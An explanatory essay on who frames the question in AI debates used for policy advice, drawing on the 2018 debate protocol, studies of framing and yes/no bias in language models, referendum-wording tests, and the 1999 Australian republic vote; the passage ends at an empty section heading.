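# Who Frames the Question in Debates Between AI Policy Advisors

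## How a debate between AI advisors is set up

In AI debate, two AI systems, called debaters, argue for rival answers to a question in front of a judge, who then picks a winner. The judge can be a person or another AI model, usually one weaker than the debaters. Three researchers at OpenAI proposed the procedure in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on problems too hard for their human supervisors to check. Governments could also use it to get advice, with policies as the rival answers and an official, a committee or a legislature as the judge.

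Before the debate starts, a framer writes the question and decides which policies the debaters may defend, which policy takes effect if no proposal wins, and which facts both sides must accept. The framer might be the judge, a clerk, the company that supplies the debaters, or a piece of software, and need not argue for anything. Political scientists have long studied how much these choices can determine the outcome in committees and elections, but the question is fairly new for debates between AI systems.

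Suppose a river floods a town every few years, and a committee of nine has to choose a response. The town could build a wall along the river, restore the wetlands upstream to hold back some of the water, buy out the homes on the lowest streets so the owners can move, or do nothing and keep repairing the damage. None of the members is a hydrologist, so the committee asks AI systems for advice.

### Why two advisers and not one

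Officials have long depended on advisers who know more than they do. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal hands a task to an agent but cannot tell beforehand how good the agent is, or afterwards whether it did the work faithfully. A politician can judge a human adviser partly by track record or known loyalties. Lucau and Voicu argue in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) that she has much less to go on when she consults a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots), because she cannot inspect the training data or the procedures that shaped its answers.

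They also gave six commercial models 15 Romanian law proposals, asked for the most likely official justification of each, and compared the results with the memoranda that accompanied the bills. Each model did this five times per bill, and another language model graded the 450 texts. The best three models averaged above 4.6 out of 5 for closeness to the official reasoning. They did well on routine bills, such as those that copy an EU directive into national law. On politically unusual bills, all six models produced plausible but unfounded reasons. The scores matter little now, because 15 bills is a small sample and newer models have overtaken all six. The pattern of failure is more worrying, since a legislator without the real memorandum would have had trouble telling the invented reasons from the sound ones.

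Checking an AI advisor's advice is possible, but it can take far more work than producing the advice did. Stanciuc (2026), in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*, reports a case that Alessandro Chiocchetti, the European Parliament's secretary-general, described in November 2026. An AI tool had given a member of the Parliament mistaken legal advice, and the institution's own lawyers spent two days showing why it was wrong. The flood committee has no legal service that could spend two days on such a check. Even an expert can find it very hard to judge the full output of an autonomous AI system directly, which is the reason *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives for studying debate.

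A second AI system might quickly do what those lawyers did. It may know as much as the first, so it can find the weak point in the advice and show it to the judge, who then has to think about only that point. The usual comparison is with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that ordinary use of an AI adviser already has this structure, and that in experiments judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. If the flood committee holds a debate about the wall instead of asking one AI, it also hears from a second system that wins only by showing what is wrong with the first one's case.

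### The protocol of 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic game in five rules:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
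5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each debater plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows a written instruction, for which Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In their proposal, the verdicts mainly train the debaters, which improve by arguing against copies of themselves. After training, a user could read just the opening answers and skip the argument. An official taking policy advice would more likely follow the whole debate and act on the verdict, but the rules can stay the same.

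The scheme depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues think experiments have to establish this for each setting. They illustrate the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Two debaters, Alice and Bob, answer Alaska and Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument to its end, without comparing all the destinations in the world or even listing everything that matters about these two.

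They also give a mathematical example that makes it easier to see why a weak judge can be enough. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 1,024. The true answer is 172, but Alice says 180. Under the rules, she must then say how many of these are below 512. If she truthfully says 97, she has committed herself to 83 in the upper half, where there are really 75. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split that range in the same way. However she divides her count, it will be wrong for at least one of the two halves, and Bob can point to that half. After ten rounds, only one number is left, and the judge tests it and finds that Alice's claim about it is false. The judge has done ten easy sums and tested one number for primality, while counting directly could have meant testing about a thousand.

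The general result comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let the judge be a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. It takes in a question q and the debaters' statements, and returns yes or no. In a debate of two statements, Alice can secure a yes exactly when

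∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

or in words, when there is some statement x she can make such that the judge says yes whatever Bob replies. Longer debates add further alternating turns: ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ and so on. A judge working alone can answer only questions in the class P, which are those that a polynomial-time procedure can solve. With one adviser supplying a solution for her to check, she reaches the class NP. Irving and colleagues prove that a debate whose length grows polynomially with the question reaches, under perfect play, every problem in PSPACE. That class takes in everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs. They present this as an analogy for human judges and not as a guarantee about them.

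The question, q, is the part of the formula that matters for framing. Alice chooses x and Bob chooses y, but no player chooses q. Under the first rule of the game, a question simply "is shown to both agents". The theorem is that good debaters can lead a limited judge to the right answer to q, and it holds even if q is a foolish question. A debater gains nothing by showing that another question would have been better, unless the judge's instructions reward that.

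Work from 2026 keeps this starting point. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), x is given before the debate begins, and the judge decides whether the transcript proves that the answer to x is y. The experimental prompts in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) give the judge a topic and two opposing statements and ask which statement is correct. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes earlier theory as concerned with the rules for what the debaters may do and how the judge should weigh their arguments. Taking the question as given is sensible for counting primes, because nobody disagrees about what the question means, but two honest clerks could easily write different questions about the flood.

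The question also limits the possible answers more than the rules suggest. In principle the debaters choose their own answers, and "Where should I go on vacation?" allows any destination. But "Should we interview Eve?", another example from Irving and colleagues, allows only yes or no. A debater might argue for no by saying that another candidate is stronger, but the verdict will still be about Eve. Debaters also can't switch to a better answer partway through. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob replies with Bali, and Alice then drops Alaska for Hawaii, Bob should win because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. This does no harm between ideal players, since Alice would have opened with the best destination. It could do a good deal of harm if someone has told one debater to defend a town's wall and the other to defend doing nothing, because neither could then switch to a better option.

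### Two systems built for policy questions

In September 2026, two research groups published systems for arguing about policy with AI. Georgina Curto of the United Nations University is a member of both groups. Both systems simulate several participants, called personas, instead of two opposing sides, and leave the human to draw conclusions from the result. Each system makes the framer's work a separate stage, so it is unusually easy to see.

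*OMOUAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one human user deliberates with AI personas. Before the debate starts, the user enters a policy claim, chooses which personas will take part, and selects the indicators the system will measure the claim against, such as some of the UN Sustainable Development Goals. Each persona is defined by three to five value commitments, the kinds of evidence it accepts, and how cautiously it reasons from that evidence. It can represent an affected group, or act as an expert who argues only from evidence or a devil's advocate who only attacks.

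The system then builds a graph in which each argument supports or attacks another one. Every argument has a base score between 0 and 1, and the policy claim starts at a neutral 0.5. A formula turns these scores into a final strength for the claim. OmouAI offers several formulas, one of which goes by the name DF-QuAD. Write b for the claim's base score, s for the combined strength of its supporters and a for that of its attackers. When s is larger than a, the claim's strength is

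b + (1 − b)(s − a)

and when a is larger, it is b − b(a − s).

Suppose the flood committee's clerk enters the claim "The town should build a flood wall". An engineer persona supports it with an argument of strength 0.8, and a persona for the downstream residents, who expect the wall to send water toward them, attacks it with an argument of strength 0.6. The claim ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6. If the clerk had not picked the downstream residents, the same argument from the engineer would have left the claim at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, even though nobody says anything false in either run.

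The clerk can repair this because OmouAI lets the user add, contest and revise arguments. If she thinks of the people downstream, she can type in their objection herself, and Vasileiou and colleagues state that the system's formulas guarantee that a user's intervention moves the verdict in the direction the user intends. The claim is harder to replace because it sits at the root of the tree of arguments. A user who would rather restore the wetlands can enter that preference only as an argument against the wall, which lowers the wall's score. The wetlands get no score unless someone starts a new deliberation about them.

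*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this preparation. The user describes a policy scenario, and a module called the Agent Builder turns the description into a list of stakeholders. In the implemented version, a language model proposes which demographic differences matter and which value system each persona will hold, although the user can supply both instead. A second module, the Debate Engine, has the personas make proposals and object to one another's, and it treats unanswered objections as conceded. A third module reports on the surviving proposals from the standpoint of several value systems. The system treats lasting disagreement as a valid result and reports it rather than trying to average it away.

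Mayoral-Macau and colleagues write that a missing voice "cannot be recovered downstream", so the list has to include at least the prominent voices in conflict. This is because each module works on the record left by earlier modules, and the proposals come from the personas. If the Agent Builder reads a scenario about "homeowners at risk of flooding" and leaves out tenants, no persona will point out that a buyout pays the landlord and leaves the tenant looking for somewhere to live. An optional module can search the internet for background before the Agent Builder runs. This might lead the Agent Builder to include tenants, depending on what the search finds and how the model uses it.

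KITA AI can also rerun old policy debates. In one mode, it limits its web searches to dates before the real debate ended and tries to reproduce the outcome. Because that outcome may already be in the model's training data, another mode changes the initial formulation of the case and checks whether the proposals change to match. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues give no figures for how much the proposals changed. A test of framing would need the same setup, but it would reword the scenario without changing the facts, and any change in the proposals would count against the system.

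Both groups present their systems as research tools that support deliberation. Vasileiou and colleagues want domain experts to evaluate the outputs before anyone considers them for a real decision. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues call KITA AI "not a decision procedure" and warn against treating its simulated stakeholders as a consultation with the population.

### How parliaments use AI now

Parliaments have taken up AI quickly, though for other kinds of work. In preliminary 2026 data from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments, 88% of parliaments reported using AI. *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), the IPU's account of a meeting in Rome of officials from 23 parliaments, gives this figure and adds that AI use is often informal and undeclared, and that adoption is running ahead of governance. The figure shows how common the tools have become,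 but it doesn't show much about how far any decision depends on them.

The full survey came out in November 2026 and covers 118 parliamentary chambers in 89 countries. Rey (2026), in *Governance, Data, Technology*, quotes its finding that accountability for AI in parliaments "remains largely unaddressed". The political uses she discusses are legislative research, drafting bills and communicating with voters. Neither she nor the IPU mentions a parliament that has AI systems argue against each other before it decides.

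The limits politicians have begun to set mostly concern the final decision. On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution stating that AI should not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, 2026). A committee that listened to two AI debaters and then voted would seem to meet that standard, even if software had drawn up the list of policies to vote on. Stanciuc reports a sharp rise in AI-written amendments at the same Parliament, so software already influences what reaches the vote.

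### What the framer decides

The framer of the flood debate makes four decisions, usually starting with the wording of the resolution, which is the exact sentence or question that the debaters receive. The same committee could ask "Should the town build a flood wall?" or "How should the town protect itself from floods?" The second question lets a debater defend the wetlands outright, but it also assumes that the town should protect itself, which makes doing nothing an awkward answer.

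The setup also includes an option set, the policies a debater may argue for. The town has four. Two debaters can argue for only two policies at a time, so someone has to leave policies out, merge them, or hold more than one debate. If someone removes buyouts from the list before the debaters see it, the committee may never learn that buyouts were possible.

The default and the order of the debates both determine what a policy has to beat. The default is the policy that stands if no proposal wins, and it is usually the status quo. If the wall loses its debate, the town presumably does nothing, but a framer could instead make the wetlands project the default. If the committee holds several debates, with each winner facing the next policy, someone also has to decide which two policies go first. Political scientists use the term agenda control for the power to influence an outcome by deciding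 what people choose between, in what order and against what alternative.

The framer's last decision is which claims the debaters may contest. A contested claim is a statement that one debater challenges, so that the judge has to rule on it. The framer can prevent a challenge by giving the claim to both debaters as an agreed fact. This is often reasonable, because the committee has limited time and some facts are obvious. But if the framer supplies the town's flood map as settled, neither debater may argue that it is twenty years old, and the committee will compare four policies for protecting streets that may no longer be the ones that flood.

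## How the wording of the question changes the answer

The flood committee's clerk can slant a resolution without writing anything false. Suppose the engineers think the wall would hold in six big floods out of ten. The clerk could write that the wall has a 60% chance of holding back the next big flood, or a 40% chance of failing. Either wording might change what the debaters argue, because they read the resolution before they write anything. It might also influence the nine members, who have to answer the question when they vote. Researchers have mostly studied these two effects separately. Computer scientists have reworded questions for language models, while pollsters and election officials have reworded them for voters.

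### The same odds in different words

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment very close to the clerk's on seven language models. They drew up 240 imaginary decisions about health, money, careers and legal or consumer rights, and gave each one a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of going well. One version of the prompt stated the chance of success, and another stated the matching chance of failure. A model saw only one version at a time and had to recommend yes, no or uncertain.

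The recommendation changed in 32.41% of 6,644 matched groups of prompts. Only 42 groups (0.63%) had a reversal between "yes" and "no", and the other 98.1% of changes involved "uncertain". Most often (in 1,301 groups), the recommendation was "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success and "no" when it gave the chance of failure. In another 681 groups, it went from "yes" to "uncertain". When the advice changed, it usually moved by one step and was more cautious when the prompt mentioned failure. A change from "uncertain" to "no" can still matter to an official, because it gives her a reason to stop when she would otherwise have had to decide for herself.

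Language models often answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. Zhang and colleagues checked this on three of the models with more conversational prompts. Two runs of the same prompt disagreed 7.12% of the time, while runs with opposite wordings disagreed 34.32% of the time.

Of the seven models, GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation most often, in 63.33% of groups, and Qwen3-VL least often, in 21.58%. GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 33.40% of groups, more often than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini (29.17%), so there is not much reason to expect that greater ability alone will remove the effect in the stronger models now available.

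When Zhang and colleagues stated both probabilities together in the prompt, the rate at which the models changed their answers fell from 34.20% to 6.68%, about the rate seen when the prompt doesn't change. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and ignore the wording only lowered the rate to 22.83%. Neither figure shows whether the advice was good, since a model that answered no to every question would be perfectly consistent. Still, the clerk can apply the remedy with almost no effort by writing that the wall has a 60% chance of holding and a 40% chance of failing.

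In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) found a much larger effect with a stranger question. They gave two prompts to 82 models from 11 families, 20 times each. In both prompts, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B survives only if enough other people also choose B. One prompt describes this as a personal risk, where you will survive if you choose A but die if you choose B and less than half of people do the same. The other describes what happens to the group, where everyone survives if more than half choose B, and those who chose B die if more than half choose A.

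The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first prompt and 68.8% with the second. Every model family chose B more often with the second prompt, but the size of the increase varied widely. The share choosing B rose from 25% to 35% for the DeepSeek models and from zero to 100% for the Mistral models.

The gap of 64.5 points probably overstates the effect of wording alone. Wang and Zhang treat the prompts as logically equivalent, but the second one never states that people who choose A are safe if A wins, so the model has to infer it. The right choice also depends on what other people will choose, and the wording is some evidence about that. If everybody reads a prompt that presents B as the way to save everyone, a sensible person might expect more people to choose B, which would make B safer. In ordinary policy advice, the wording usually doesn't change how well an option works. A flood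 wall is equally strong however it is described to a committee, for example, so the study of gains and losses is a better guide there. But a framer could easily leave one consequence for the reader to infer, and the omission would look innocent.

Both experiments asked the models for their own choice, so the results are most relevant to debates in which the debaters pick their answers, as in the 2018 protocol, or in which another model is the judge. A debater told to defend the wall can't answer "uncertain".

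The wording might still affect how that debater argues. Zhang and colleagues had three people rate 140 pairs of answers without knowing which prompt each answer responded to. On a five-point scale, answers to the failure wording scored higher for the risk they conveyed (3.51 against 3.24) and for how firmly they directed the user (3.55 against 3.23). The differences are small, but they appear in the text a judge would read. Researchers could test assigned debaters directly with a system like KITA AI, which already reruns debates from an altered description of the case.

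### A lean towards "no"

Many resolutions call for a yes or a no, and a language model may lean towards one of those words regardless of the question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on moral dilemmas. Their second study, which had 490 human participants, found that the models other than GPT-4o tended to answer no, and found no such tendency in people. Rephrasing the question could therefore change a model's decision even when the physical action stayed the same. The models' tendency appeared across different models, prompting methods and types of dilemma, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*.

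The clerk might write the flood committee's question as "Should the town buy out the homes on the lowest streets?" or "Should the town let the families on the lowest streets stay?" A model that tends to answer no would reject the buyout under the first wording and recommend something like it under the second.

Cheung and colleagues also found that the models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did. On the resolution "Should the town build a flood wall?", this tendency and the tendency to answer no both count against the wall. If the clerk writes "Should the town go on without a flood wall?", the preference for inaction favours yes while the other tendency still favours no, and it would be hard to predict which has the larger effect.

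Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the same thing on a larger scale, with nearly 38,000 question variations on legal texts. Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with statements an interviewer puts to them, a tendency called acquiescence bias. Braun expected that models trained on human writing might do the same. He took questions with two possible answers, such as whether a contract clause is valid or void, and reworded them in forms such as "Is this clause valid?" and "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"

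In English, the five models favoured "no", the reverse of what people do. Moving from the neutral question to the plain yes/no version raised the number of answers for the second option (here, "void") by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Braun also asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" means that the clause is valid. Four of the five models still gave more "no" answers than the neutral question would predict, so they favoured the word itself rather than disagreement. In German and Polish, the phrasing also changed the answers, but not in a consistent direction.

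The newest model in Braun's test dates from January 2025, and all five had to answer in one word, which gave them no room to reason. But *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current models, including those that reason before they answer, still have extreme leanings, some towards yes and others towards no. A framer who knows which model will judge could choose wording that takes advantage of its leaning. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements also shifted when the labels on the options changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

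This kind of bias is fairly easy to measure. Earlier researchers gave a model an input with no content, recorded how strongly it favoured each answer, and divided that bias out of its later answers. A committee that can't adjust the model in this way could ask an AI judge about the resolution twice, once worded for building the wall and once for not building it. If the judge answers no both times, the committee should not act on either verdict.

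### Tests on voters

Wording also affects people's answers, though people don't share the models' lean towards no. Researchers usually measure these effects with a split-ballot experiment. The Franklin & Marshall College Poll, which ran one on a Pennsylvania ballot question in 2016, explains that pollsters randomly give people different forms of a question, so that the groups differ only in what they read.

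The UK's Electoral Commission tests questions before a referendum. The *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* requires it to consider the wording in a referendum bill and publish any views it has on whether voters will understand it. In practice the Commission also looks at whether the question is neutral, and it has twice had a question changed mainly for that reason.

In 2012 the Scottish Government wanted to ask, "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The Electoral Commission hired a research firm to test the question on the public. Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence* describes interviews with 203 people and ten focus groups with another 62. People understood the question and could answer it as they intended, but many, including supporters of independence, thought that "Do you agree" might lead voters towards yes. The pollster Ashcroft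 (2013), in *Electoral Commission rejects SNP’s biased referendum question*, quotes a participant who felt free to say no but found that "it goes against the grain with that word".

Ipsos recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?", which people found as clear as the original wording and more neutral. The Scottish Government and both campaigns accepted the new wording at once, as the University of Edinburgh's *A Question of Fairness?* notes.

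The participants didn't expect the original wording to have a major effect on the result. They thought it would sway only people who were very undecided or "easily led". Figures in UK Parliament's *Current separation referendum question "biased" says Scottish Affairs Committee* (2012) suggest that wording can do more than that. They come from a survey of 3,900 Scottish adults that used three versions of the question:

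| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Do you agree that Scotland should become an independent country? | 41% | 59% |
| The same, with "or disagree" added | 39% | 61% |
| Should Scotland become an independent country or should it remain part of the United Kingdom? | 33% | 67% |

If a third of the sample answered each version, the two-point drop after adding "or disagree" could be due to chance. The further six-point drop, which came when the question named the alternative, is much less likely to be due to chance. The word "agree" may therefore have been a smaller problem than mentioning only one of the two outcomes.

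An eight-point difference could change the result in an evenly divided committee, though it might not in a lopsided one. Suppose each of the nine flood committee members decides independently, with a 46% chance of voting for the wall under one wording and a 54% chance under the other. The chance of a majority for the wall then rises from about 40% to about 60%. This is only a rough illustration, because real committee members influence one another. Still, the Scottish participants' reassurance wouldn't help much here, because if four members firmly support the wall and four firmly oppose it, the one undecided member determines the result.

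The Commission applied the same standard to the referendum on leaving the European Union. The bill's question was "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers yes and no. The Electoral Commission (2015) tested it in five focus groups and 89 individual interviews, and consulted campaigners, academics and specialists in plain language. People complained that the question mentioned only the option to remain, and that "yes" was the answer for the status quo.

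The Commission didn't think the wording was significantly leading. It worried more that people on the losing side would regard the result as illegitimate, particularly if the country voted to remain. It recommended adding "or leave the European Union" to the question and replacing the answers "yes" and "no" with "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union". The government accepted the recommendation.

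Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum* reports that two polling firms had already compared similar wordings on split samples. With the change of wording, the lead for staying in the EU fell from 18 points to 10 in ICM's poll and from 27 to 18 in ComRes's. These polls can't show that the change decided the June 2016 referendum, which Leave won by less than four points. They took place a year before the vote, when few people were paying much attention to Europe, and voters heard months of campaigning before they saw the ballot paper.

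The history of the EU question also shows how removing one fault can introduce another. In 2013 the Electoral Commission worried that an earlier version would confuse people who weren't sure whether the UK was already a member. The word "remain" made this clear, but LSE's *The Electoral Commission’s advice to Parliament* quotes the Commission's finding that every yes/no version it tested still seemed somewhat biased to people. Democratic Audit's *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions* notes that people had not raised such worries about "Should Scotland be an independent country?", also a yes/no question, and that "remain" may have prompted them by implying a direction.

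When the Scottish Government was preparing for a possible second independence vote, the Electoral Commission wanted to review the question again even if the wording stayed the same, according to Holyrood's *Electoral Commission would want to review Yes/No question ahead of indyref2* (2019). This method seems right to me, since what a question suggests to voters can change with events.

### Whether an opponent can undo the slant

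A defender of AI debate could accept all of this and reply that it describes people and models who read a question on their own. In a debate, the side hurt by slanted wording has a strong reason to point it out and may be very good at doing so.

There is some evidence for this reply. In 2010, researchers showed about 6,100 Americans descriptions of two ballot measures, one banning same-sex marriage and the other overturning a ban on public funding of abortions. Different people read different descriptions of the same measure, and some also saw which well-known interest groups supported or opposed it. The description changed how people said they would vote, but much less among those who saw the endorsements. A debate provides much more information than a list of endorsements, so it might reduce the effect of the wording even further.

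Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault tested opposing arguments more directly in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004). They asked people, for example, whether a hateful group should be free to hold a rally. Some people first heard about free speech, some about the risk of violence, and others about both. Hearing only one side moved opinion toward that side. People who heard both mostly took the position that fitted their existing political values. If debate always worked like this, a slanted resolution would do little harm as long as the other side could reply.

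In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman separated strong frames from weak ones by first asking a separate group of people how persuasive each one was. On a proposal to limit a city's growth, preserving open space was a strong argument in favour, and higher housing costs were a strong argument against. Two strong frames on opposite sides roughly cancelled out. When people saw a strong frame and an opposing weak one, their opinions moved towards the strong one, even if the weak one was repeated. Sometimes the weak frame pushed people further towards the other side.

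Sniderman and Theriault's result therefore seems to depend on both sides having a strong frame available. A strong frame needn't be true or relevant, because Chong and Druckman measured strength by how persuasive people found the frame. Using two equally capable AI debaters would remove the unfairness that comes from a difference in skill, but one side might still have stronger arguments about the wording.

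Suppose the clerk writes, "Do you agree that the town should protect its families with a flood wall?" The debater on the other side can explain that "protect" assumes the wall will work. But its audience may have just read a sentence about protecting families, and a point about word choice probably frames the issue less strongly than that. The protocol also limits how much each side may say. If each side gets four short statements and the debater uses one on the wording, it has three left for the cost of the wall and the water it would send downstream, while its opponent can use all four on the benefits.

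How much a debater can correct a slanted question depends on the kind of slant. If the clerk gives only the 60% chance of success, the opponent can add the 40% chance of failure so that the judge has both numbers. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this would remove most of the effect on an AI judge. The opponent can't do the same for "protect" or "agree", because those words have no exact counterpart. He can only warn the judge to disregard them, and in that experiment the models still changed their advice 22.83% of the time even when prompted to look past the wording. A human judge who accepts the warning has a similar difficulty, because she knows the word is loaded but not how far to correct for it, and she might correct too much.

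The debater may not detect the slant in the question, in which case it will probably argue without challenging the assumption behind it. Both debaters get the same resolution, and under the 2018 protocol they may be copies of one model. Using models from different companies might help, but all 11 model families in Wang and Zhang's study moved in the same direction.

Even if a debater notices that the question is loaded and persuades the judge of this, the judge still has to answer it as written. One committee member might agree that the clerk's resolution is loaded and still want the wall. Another might vote no partly to protest the wording, and the committee would record that vote as opposition to the wall.

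The Electoral Commission avoided much of this trouble in 2015 by naming both outcomes in the EU referendum question. The clerk could likewise ask "Should the town build a flood wall or restore the wetlands?", which gives each side a policy to defend and removes the bias toward "yes". But the referendum question had only two possible answers, and the town has four policies to consider. A question that names only the wall and the wetlands leaves out the other two.

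## Reducing many policies to two sides

The flood committee has four policies, but a debate has room for only two sides. The clerk can leave a policy out, combine several into one side, or pair the policy she favours with a weak rival. Each of these choices can change what the town does, even if the resolution's wording is perfectly neutral.

Suppose the nine members form three blocs of three. After hearing everything there is to know about the four policies, they would rank them like this:

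| Bloc | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall bloc | wall | wetlands | buyouts | nothing |
| Wetlands bloc | wetlands | buyouts | wall | nothing |
| Buyout bloc | buyouts | wetlands | wall | nothing |

Four policies make six possible pairs, and the rankings settle all of them:

| Debate | Result |
|---|---|
| Wetlands against wall | Wetlands win, 6 to 3 |
| Wetlands against buyouts | Wetlands win, 6 to 3 |
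| Buyouts against wall | Buyouts win, 6 to 3 |
| Nothing against any of the other three | Nothing loses, 9 to 0 |

The wetlands option beats each of the others head-to-head, so it will win any debate in which the clerk includes it. Political scientists call such an option a Condorcet winner, and there is a good case that it is what the committee wants.

If the clerk prefers buyouts, she can leave the wetlands off the list, and buyouts will beat the wall. If she prefers the wall, she has to leave off buyouts too. The committee then chooses between the wall and doing nothing, and votes 9 to 0 for the wall, even though six members rank it third out of four. In general, the clerk can get any policy adopted if it beats at least one other, because she can pair it with that one. Here she can get any of the four except doing nothing, which loses to all the others.

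Many of the best-known results about agenda control depend on a majority cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The clerk doesn't need a cycle, and the majorities here consistently rank the wetlands first, buyouts second, the wall third and doing nothing last. She doesn't need a committee either, because a mayor with the same ranking as the wetlands bloc, asked to choose between the wall and doing nothing, will sensibly choose the wall, and the town will get the mayor's third choice.

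A large majority doesn't show that the wall is the best policy either. A 9 to 0 vote shows that the wall is better than nothing, which nobody doubted. If anything, a unanimous vote is a reason to ask who chose the alternative, since the wall wins by the most when it is compared with the weakest policy on the list.

Better debaters would not help much, because the AI that defends doing nothing could make the best honest case possible and still lose. It could also argue that members should reject the wall in favor of the wetlands. That might work if they believed that a vote against the wall would lead to the wetlands, but they would be betting on a later decision that nobody has promised them. Millions of Australians faced a similar choice in 1999.

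### A republic that was not on the ballot

On 6 November 1999, Australians voted on whether to replace the Queen and her representative, the Governor-General, with a president appointed by two-thirds of Parliament. They rejected the change by 54.9% to 45.1%. Polls through the 1990s had regularly shown people favouring a republic by about two to one, although many were undecided.

Higley and McAllister (2002), in *Elite division and voter confusion*, explain the result with a survey taken just after the vote. It asked people for their first choice among three systems, one of which had not been on the ballot:

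| First choice | All voters | Yes voters | No voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| President elected by the people | 55% | 60% | 49% |
| President appointed by Parliament | 21% | 39% | 3% |
| Keep the Queen and Governor-General | 24% | 1% | 48% |

The monarchy won the referendum even though it was the first choice of about a quarter of the voters. Direct election, which was not on the ballot, was the first choice of more than half. An option that a majority ranks first beats any rival head to head, so direct election was the Condorcet winner in this survey, like the wetlands in the flood example.

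Pyke, in *Conservative voters are surprisingly direct*, went back to the same survey and also counted people's second choices. He treated a person as a likely Yes for one kind of republic if they ranked it first, or second behind the other kind. On this count, 45.1% would have voted for a president appointed by Parliament, exactly the share who did. For a directly elected president, the figure was 69%. Pyke admits that some errors probably cancelled out to produce the exact match. The 69% is probably too high as a forecast, because there was never a campaign against direct election, and support for a republic fell steadily during most of the 1999 campaign.

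A constitutional convention chose the republican model in 1998. The prime minister, John Howard, opposed a republic, and his government controlled the wording of the question, but he promised at the convention to put a republican model to the voters if clear support for one emerged, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *1999 Referendum Report and Statistics*. Voters had elected half of the 152 delegates and governments had appointed the rest. The delegates rejected the direct-election models in the early rounds, and 73 of them eventually backed appointment by Parliament, with 57 against and 22 abstaining.

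Many of the delegates who rejected direct election were republicans. They thought that an elected president would become a partisan figure with growing powers, and that the constitutional changes needed would cause the whole proposal to fail. Well-meaning people can remove an option because they consider it unwise, and voters who want it still can't choose it.

Howard's first draft of the question didn't mention that the president would replace the Queen, and republicans complained that this favoured a No vote. His cabinet was split and he lacked a majority in the Senate, so he gave way and added the missing words. The election analyst Bonham (2023) calls the final version "a very fair referendum question", and its wording probably was fair. It passes the kind of test that the UK's Electoral Commission applies, but it still left out the most popular answer.

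Supporters of direct election disagreed about whether to vote for the proposal. By Higley and McAllister's count, 26% of all voters favored direct election but voted Yes anyway, while another 22% wanted a republic but voted No because Parliament would choose the president. Two prominent supporters of direct election sat on the official No committee, which told "real democrats" to reject the proposal and hold out for an elected president. The monarchy remained, and Higley and McAllister thought another referendum unlikely to succeed in the medium term.

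There is some evidence that leaving out direct election did less harm than these figures suggest. *Deliberation and Referendum Voting*, by Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues, describes a weekend meeting of 347 people recruited from a random sample, held two weeks before the vote. The participants read balanced briefing papers, talked in small groups and questioned experts and politicians. First-choice support for direct election fell from 51.5% to 20.5%, while support for appointment by Parliament rose from 21% to 64%. The share intending to vote Yes rose from 57% to 73%. Many had apparently come to think an election would make the presidency too political.

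So the convention may have left out an option that voters would have abandoned after thinking about it. The participants knew which model was on the ballot, which may have given them an extra reason to support it. But they changed their minds at a meeting that covered direct election as well as the other two systems. In an AI debate restricted to the Queen and an appointed president, neither debater would have had much reason to explain what was wrong with electing one. An option that is left out can't win, but it also escapes criticism, and people who go on believing in it may never accept the result.

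### Two penalties on one side of the house

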